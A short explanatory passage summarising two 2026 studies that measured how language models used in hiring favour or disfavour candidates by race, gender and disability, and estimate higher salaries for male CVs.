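Reducing bias against one group can also leave bias against another in place. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

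The direction of bias can depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, in the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The male and female versions differed in some descriptive wording, which explained part of the gap. When the wording was the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three of the four models tested. A prompt that equalises interview decisions could therefore leave a pay gap in the other direction, so an employer that uses the model for both tasks would have to test both.
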